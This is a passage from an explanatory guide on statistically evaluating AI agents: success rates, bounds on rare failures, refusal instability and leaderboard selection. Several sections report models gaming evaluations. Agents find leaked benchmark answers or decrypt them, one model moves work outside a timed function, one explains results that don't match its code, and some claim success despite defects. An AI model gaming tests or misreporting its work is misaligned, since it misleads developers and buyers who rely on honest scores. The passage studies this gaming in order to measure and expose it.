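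The estimate at 99% depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If the model with a 27-hour horizon had a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about two hours and its 99% horizon would be 16 seconds, compared with 24 minutes under the other curve. Both 99% figures are extrapolations into a range with very little data.

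METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, for good reasons. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty grader that rejected every answer, even a perfect model couldn't score above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates so far.

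Even the 50% figures are uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. The human task times add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of growth changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

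Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents doing the company's own research. They finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is much weaker performance than finishing half of all 27-hour tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His ratios are rough, because he inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of model ability, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible.

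The shop can skip the curve. Its requests all take an employee a few minutes, and it has thousands of them, so it can measure the success rate it needs directly on those requests.

### When every attempt needn't succeed

pass^k treats one failure in k as a failure of the whole set. That is too strict if somebody catches the failure before it does any harm, and a second attempt can then put it right. A programmer whose assistant writes code that fails its tests can ask again, and she loses a minute. For her, pass@k is closer to the truth, as long as the tests recognise a correct program.

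Retries help only with some kinds of failure. Suppose the refund agent now drafts a decision, and a program checks the draft before any money moves. The program accepts every correct draft and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. After a rejection the agent tries again, up to three attempts in total, and an employee takes over if the program rejects all three drafts. The table compares the two imaginary agents from earlier, each with a pass@1 of 80%.

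| Agent | Attempts allowed | Correct decision | Wrong decision accepted | Passed to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 1 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Erratic | up to 3 | 97.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Steady | 1 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Steady | up to 3 | 80% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

Retries nearly eliminate the employee's work with the erratic agent, but they slightly increase the number of wrong decisions. They do harm with the steady agent, because it never gets the difficult fifth of requests right, and each new attempt is only another chance for the checker to approve a wrong draft. If the checker always makes the same judgement about the same mistake, the extra attempts change nothing. A shop that knew only the pass@1 of 80% couldn't tell whether to allow retries.

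Human review relaxes the requirement in a similar way. Rabanser and colleagues add that some variation can even be welcome in a tool whose output somebody reviews, since a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible. If the refund agent is right 90% of the time and an employee catches 95% of its mistakes, only one request in 200 ends in a wrong decision. The shop has to measure that 95% as carefully as it measures the agent, for instance by adding known mistakes to the decisions the employee reviews.

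An employee who reads every request in full may save little time over doing the work herself. The shop would rather have her read only the doubtful ones, but she will miss many mistakes if the agent's confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong decisions. If its confidence is no better than guessing, reading the 20% of decisions it is least sure about will catch only about 20% of its mistakes.

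## How many clean tests rule out a rare failure

One of the shop's four thresholds allowed no failures. The agent must never send a refund of more than 500 dollars to the wrong person, and in 4,000 attempts it never did. The shop now wants to know how often the agent could still make this mistake after release.

### The limit after a clean test

If the agent fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, its chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The shop can therefore find the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

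(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate, by the same reasoning as the earlier bound for a single success. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when there are more than about thirty trials. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a million uses |
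|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | up to 1 |

For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that turns plain English into a formal language for engineering designs. The tool succeeded in all 604 test cases, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, and even that limit applies only to cases like those tested.

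The true failure rate may be far below this limit, or even zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a test turns up no harmful answers, the exact lower limit on their probability is zero. A clean test therefore can't show whether the failure is rare or impossible. A small test will also often miss a real problem. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a failure.

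A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A team that had planned 3,000 trials to show a failure rate below 0.1% would then need about 4,700 in total, with no second failure.

### Trials that count for less

With 4,000 clean attempts, the rule of three gives the shop a limit of 0.075%, which is much too optimistic. Most of the test consisted of requests like a customer asking for 80 dollars back for her own kettle, which gave the agent hardly any opportunity to send 500 dollars to a stranger. The test had only 80 trials that matter here, the fraudulent requests in which somebody tried to get another person's money.

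Even if all 80 test requests were for more than 500 dollars, the upper limit on the failure rate for such requests would be 3.7%, assuming the repeated attempts add no information. The shop gets about 50 fraudulent requests a month. If they were all like the ones in the test, the clean result would still be consistent with nearly two large refunds a month going to the wrong person.

If the repeats do add information, the earlier formula for related tasks estimates how much. Say a tester runs 300 trials as ten attempts on each of 30 prompts, and the correlation between attempts at the same prompt is 0.5. Dividing 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, gives the equivalent of about 55 independent trials, so the limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

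This is an approximation because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. If a few prompts fail half the time and the others never fail, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 4.8%.

When every attempt passes, the tester can't see whether failures would have clustered on a few prompts, so a clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% at a correlation of 0 to almost 10% at a correlation of 1. The tester has to assume a value for the correlation, preferably one from similar tests in which some attempts failed.

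Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what an assessor can claim when she isn't sure that trials are independent. They found cases in which a clean record gave less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a few isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in clusters. After a perfect record, it's still possible that the system fails rarely but then many times in a row, and that the test happened to fall between two clusters.

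### Refusals that change from one attempt to the next

Testers often try each harmful request once and record whether the model refused. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tried 876 harmful prompts on four models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model tested, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of prompts.

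Some of that variation came from changing the temperature, which a released product normally wouldn't do. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the label changed across the five seeds for 13 to 24% of prompts, and at 0 it changed for 5 to 12%. Some also came from having a separate label for partial help. The average across models fell from 24.9% with three labels to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as a refusal.

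The grader caused some of the changes. For 154 prompts, one model gave exactly the same answer with all five seeds at temperature 0, but the grader still labeled the identical answers inconsistently for 9 of those prompts. Most of the instability was probably real, but these percentages slightly overstate it.

Larsen recommends at least three attempts per prompt, because the most common label among three attempts agreed with the most common label among all twenty about 95% of the time. This is a sensible way to find out what a model usually does, but a poor way to look for rare failures. If a model helps with a harmful request once in twenty attempts, its most common label is still refusal, and three attempts would miss the harmful behaviour 86% of the time.

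In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, using no tricks to get around the models' training. The table compares one attempt at temperature 0 with 10,000 attempts at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
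| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one attempt, four of the models look almost equally safe. After 10,000 they are far apart.

With so many attempts, even a very good grader could produce much of this effect by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The grader seems to have done better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because 82% of requests got through all 10,000 attempts without being flagged.

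Some failures are common on particular prompts. From repeated answers to the harmful prompts in the JailbreakBench test, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) found a 90% probability that the tested model handles at least one of them safely less than 2% of the time. Ten attempts at that prompt would reveal the problem almost at once, but a tester who spent them on other prompts would miss it. Testers looking for rare failures therefore need both many prompts and many attempts.

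The models in Larsen's study and in Angell and colleagues' study are all small and have public weights. The leading systems of 2026 may refuse more consistently, but they also receive far more requests. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

### Why safety engineers don't rely on testing alone

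Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when aircraft began to depend on software. Regulators wanted some civil aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that a system met this requirement.

They considered an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate and watches the system run for a time t₀ without failing. Her probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, 4,000 clean requests would give the shop an even chance of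 getting through the next 4,000, about twelve days of its traffic, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

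Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer to find. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the shop fixes its agent after a wrong refund, the clean trials from before the repair are weak evidence about the new version, and it is safest to start counting again.

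Computing has since become much cheaper, and a language model doesn't have to run in real time on an aircraft. A company could run three million attempts in parallel in a few days if it could pay for them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that very large simulated tests had become possible, but argued that doubts about the harness and the grader then matter more.

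If the grader catches only half of the failures, n trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, not 3/n. If the grader never recognises a certain type of failure, no number of clean trials puts an upper limit on how often that type happens.

Littlewood and Strigini also objected when people cited them as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available.

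### Adding evidence about the design

The main reply to this argument is that evaluators can have evidence about the failure rate before they test. Suppose the shop builds a simple program, separate from the model, that blocks any refund over 500 dollars unless the money goes back to the card that paid for the order. If an engineer inspects that program line by line and finds it sound, the shop has good reason, before running any tests, to expect that very few large refunds will go to the wrong person.

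Bayesian statistics combines such a belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify that much detail, and if the test produced no failures, the details they made up could determine the conclusion. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a statement the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million". Of all the complete sets of beliefs that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

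Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out the result for self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and let p be the higher rate that she wants to rule out. After n clean trials, the lowest confidence she can have that the rate is at most p is:

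θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the worst case, a good system only just meets its goal and a bad one is only just worse than p, which makes the two hardest to tell apart.

In the example, the goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and testing had to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If there is 90% confidence before testing that the car meets the goal, the conservative method requires only 69 million. If that prior confidence is 10%, it requires 476 million, which is more than the ordinary calculation does.

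The shop could use the same formula to show that wrong large refunds happen on at most one request in 10,000. Without prior evidence, it would need about 30,000 clean trials. If it is already 90% sure that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about 7,500, and if it is only 10% sure, about 52,000.

Much of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior evidence. A shop that was already 95% sure would need no tests, so an outsider should examine the reasons for its prior confidence as carefully as the test results. Zhao and colleagues add that no amount of clean testing can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely failure rates below that goal are.

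Littlewood and Strigini had already considered combining evidence in this way and expected only a modest improvement for the most demanding requirements. Their scepticism applies more strongly to a language model, since nobody can inspect it line by line. A simple check around the model is a better source of prior confidence.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Salako and Muhammad warn in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that small departures from independence can change the conclusions considerably. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies related ideas to language models and defines reliability as the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed.

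### Sampling where failures are likely

A tester can also learn more from each trial by focusing on requests that are likely to fail, then weighting the results by how common those requests are. Suppose one request in 200 comes from a thief using a stolen account. The shop tests 3,000 such requests and finds three wrong refunds, a rate of 0.1%. Because such requests make up only 0.5% of traffic, the estimated rate of these failures across all requests is one in 200,000. If the shop tested a random sample of its traffic instead, it would need about 200,000 requests, on average, to see one such failure.

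This works only for the dangers the shop thought of. If it also ran 3,000 ordinary requests without a wrong refund, the failure rate on ordinary requests could still be 0.1%, or 200 times the risk it measured from stolen accounts.

Angell and colleagues apply *importance sampling*, a general statistical method, to a model's answers to a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the real model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe one, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

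With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and overall it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not need an unsafe version of the model. They start many answers with the real model and pause them at intervals. At each pause, they copy the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and split each original's weight among its copies. They also drop some of the common harmless answers and transfer their weight to those that remain. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

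Both methods are unbiased, meaning their estimates would be right on average over many repetitions. But a single estimate can be zero even when the true probability isn't, if no sample reaches the rare answer. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model from a provider doesn't have.

A precise estimate of the failure rate for one request may be a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Ten thousand tests of the original wording would probably have produced no harmful answers, which would have been misleading about how the model handles rewordings of the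 same request.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation between requests. They estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test request, even if the model never gives one, and use the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst result to expect from a much larger number of requests.

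In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They justify the method with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows.

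They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The predictions were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

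The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same predictions as the 72%, the ones outside the tenfold range were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to test more, but it would be a weak basis for promising that a failure won't happen.

Most of these results also concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale word. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%.

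Every forecast assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Angell and colleagues also successfully predicted the worst case among unseen requests, but they had split their rewordings at random, so many of the "unseen" requests were probably rewordings of test requests. Real customers find new things to ask for, and fraudsters change their approach when it fails. No number of clean random trials can show that someone searching for a failure is unlikely to find one, because that person chooses the requests and can keep trying until one works.

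## How a good score can arise without the ability

Running a test more often makes its score more precise, but it doesn't correct an error that recurs on every run. The model may have seen the answers before, it may satisfy the grader without doing the work, or the grader may be wrong. If a developer publishes only its best result, extra runs make the problem worse by giving it more chances to get a lucky score.

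### Choosing the best run

Suppose the refund agent averages 90% and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as it did for several of the coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study. A shop that runs the test once will report 90% on average, but one that runs it ten times and reports the best score will report 92.3% on average, because the highest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

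| Runs to choose from | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

The same thing happens if the shop writes ten equally good sets of instructions, tests each once and keeps the winner.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site rates the models from these votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes against the lower-rated model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions at once and published a score only for the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 over three months, and academic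 laboratories had none.

To see how much luck could affect a score, the team submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

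How much a company gains by choosing among versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the result depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, which the researchers set arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for.

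The overlap is a weak defense because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena's better argument is that votes keep arriving after release. Nobody used those votes to choose which version to publish, so a lucky lead fades as they accumulate. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This doesn't address the blogger Simon Willison's complaint that the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well each company builds models.

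An ordinary test doesn't collect new votes, but the shop can get the same protection by testing its chosen version again on new tasks and reporting only the new score.

Developers can also test a model at several settings and report only the best score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives two results on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. The model scored 62.7% with high reasoning effort and 59.5% with the maximum. Anthropic put the lower figure in its summary table "to avoid cherry-picking", because it had used maximum effort for the other results there. The higher figure would have put the model slightly ahead of its predecessor and GPT-5.2, but with the lower one it trails both.

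When testing for dangerous abilities, Anthropic combines the highest scores from any saved version of the model. Choosing the best result is reasonable in this case because overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it.

### Answers the model has seen or can find

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers, and an agent with web access may find them during the test. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the tasks it hasn't seen and every task whose answer has leaked. If 10% of the answers have leaked, its expected score is 0.9 × 60% + 10%, or 64%. Repeating the test won't reveal that leaks raised the score by four points. Since a memorised answer tends to come out right every time, leaks can also make an agent look more consistent than it is.

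The Princeton team found three leaks in the harness it used for GAIA, the set of assistant tasks in its reliability study. The harness passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the question's file, which also held the correct answer. The folder names for attachments contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. In many cases, agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Princeton removed the answers from the files and the benchmark's name from the folders. It couldn't cut off the web, because many GAIA tasks require browsing, so it blocked the common sites that host copies, but an agent could still find a copy on an unblocked site.

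BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, has the same weakness. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the test's answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the model's published scores after improving its method of detecting answers reached in an unintended way. For a single agent, the new method found three more such answers. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The agents got 8 of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have fallen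 by about 0.9 points.

A pass that relied on a leaked answer doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without it. The corrections are small, but they cover only the leaks that Anthropic's method detected, which the earlier version of the method had missed.

A coding test can leak its answers through the software project's history, which usually records every change, including the repair that the task asks for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped a test called SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from these histories. The research group Epoch AI guards against this in its own coding tests by deleting all history after the date of the bug report and cutting off network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* describes.

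A model can also score higher after practicing on similar questions, without seeing the test's answers. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The result is still good evidence that practice can raise a score on one kind of test much more than it raises general ability.

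### Passing without doing the task

A model can find a shortcut to a good score even when no answers have leaked. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on command-line work, and one of its tasks is to make a piece of software run faster. The grader times only one function. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave this task to Claude Fable 5.2 with a target that was hard to reach honestly. The model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the timed function and tailored its code to the examples in the test. These changes would improve the measured time more than they would help people who use the software.

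peralice also ran the model on a set of tasks built to tempt agents into cheating. It took shortcuts in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative, and they don't estimate how often either model cheats on ordinary tasks. The most useful detail concerns the grading. peralice at first took the flagged attempts for false alarms, because the model's explanations looked honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its explanations were different from the numbers in its code.

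A shortcut can also arise by accident. Suppose the shop made its 100 fraudulent test requests in one afternoon, using accounts created that day. An agent that refuses every request from a new account would catch all the fraud in the test without looking at any receipts, but it would pay a real thief who had broken into a five-year-old account. The shop could prevent this by giving the honest test accounts the same creation date.

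### How OpenAI came to abandon SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 repair tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used, was a standard coding test for new models until February 2026. The tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source projects, and the tests that check a model's repair are the ones the project's programmers wrote for their own repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping the ones that seemed fair.

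By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and that they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

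In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault, but the programmers had originally repaired three, and the tests checked all three.

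The engineers looked only at tasks that had given o3 trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It represents about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 they didn't examine. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

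Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

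The leaks made the faulty tests more harmful. When a test requires a name that nobody could guess, a model that remembers the answer passes, even if it is a worse programmer than the models that fail. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro.

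In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its earlier recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have been passing some of them. Weak tests explain part of this, since the engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was a test that accepted incomplete repairs.

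Even a repair that passes sound tests may not be good enough to use. METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review AI-written repairs that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected many of these repairs. The review covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and maintainers may reject a working repair because they dislike how it is written.

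Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score seems the most useful to a buyer, since it shows whether the leading model stays ahead when the doubtful tasks are removed.

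### What a mistaken grader does to a score

Suppose a refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly. The grader wrongly rejects 2% of its correct decisions and wrongly accepts 30% of its mistakes. The expected score is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 91.2%. More attempts will bring the score closer to 91.2% rather than the agent's true rate of 90%.

The error is larger when the shop compares two versions. If a new version handles 95% correctly, its expected score is 94.6%, so a real gain of 5 points looks like 3.4. The shop can correct for this if employees check a sample of the grader's decisions and work out both error rates:

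true rate = (score − share of mistakes accepted) / (1 − share of mistakes accepted − share of correct work rejected)

The corrected success rate here is (0.912 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.02), or 0.90. But the correction depends on a good estimate of the share of mistakes the grader accepts, and a good agent makes few mistakes from which to estimate it. If the 30% came from the grader accepting three mistakes out of ten, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, and the corrected success rate could be anywhere from 82% to 92%.

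The formula also assumes that the grader treats all agents alike, and model graders often don't. When the two judges in *AgentLens* disagreed, each usually preferred the model from its own family. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study of agents that announce success after failing, in which Advani and colleagues measured another bias. Confident wording swayed the model judges, and none scored above 0.65 at telling false announcements from true ones, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. With a judge like that, a developer could raise an agent's score by making the agent sound more certain.

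Models have become much better at finding errors in written work. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how many known errors model checkers detected in papers that evaluate public policies. One checker found 99% in July 2026, whereas the best checkers a year and a half earlier found about 30%. The detection rate does not measure bias, so a checker that called everything wrong would score 100%.

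### Checking passes one at a time

Sediqin and colleagues used four checks to see whether individual passes deserved their scores. They ran five agents on 108 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, a set of long professional tasks such as pricing a financial option. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on the 50 tasks that all five agents later repeated. The team then applied the same checks to 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench from runs by five agents on its public leaderboard.

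| Check | Reason a pass fails | *Agents' Last Exam* (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | The grader, run again on the saved work, doesn't confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| Source of the answer | The agent didn't visibly compute the answer, or the check reached no verdict | 31 | 19 |
| Final report | The agent claimed success despite a concrete defect | 7 | 12 |
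| Repetition | Five repeats didn't all land in the same band (pass, partial or fail) | 20 | 68 |
| Passes that clear all four | | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

A pass can fail several checks, so the same result can appear in more than one row. In one medical task, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks, the grader confirmed them, and the agent's report matched the result. But the agent had copied its answer from the task description instead of computing it. It succeeded in three of five repeats.

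The 65 passes that failed a check on *Agents' Last Exam* aren't all false. Ten counted as failures because their grader wouldn't run outside its original setting. Without those ten, 19 of 74 passes, or 25.7%, held up under every check. A pass that failed only the repetition check may have been a real success that the agent can't repeat every time. Regrading gives stronger evidence against a score. When the benchmark's own grader ran again on the same work, it returned a failure for 23 passes.

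The check on sources found 22 unearned passes. In most of the cases it flags, the answer is correct but doesn't appear in anything the agent read or in the output of any command it ran. The team inspected every case the check had flagged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on both failed and passed tasks, and upheld them all. Even so, these cases show only that nobody could trace a computation, and an agent might have worked out some answers in reasoning that the log doesn't include. The check also misses some cheating. When the team planted correct answers in honest work, the check caught 36 of 38 that had no source but only 2 of 45 that a script had written.

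GPT-5.5 judged the unclear cases. It belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol received the most adverse verdicts, so there is no sign that the judge favored it. On Terminal-Bench, the judge had little effect, because regrading and repetition alone accounted for 90 of the 104 rejected passes.

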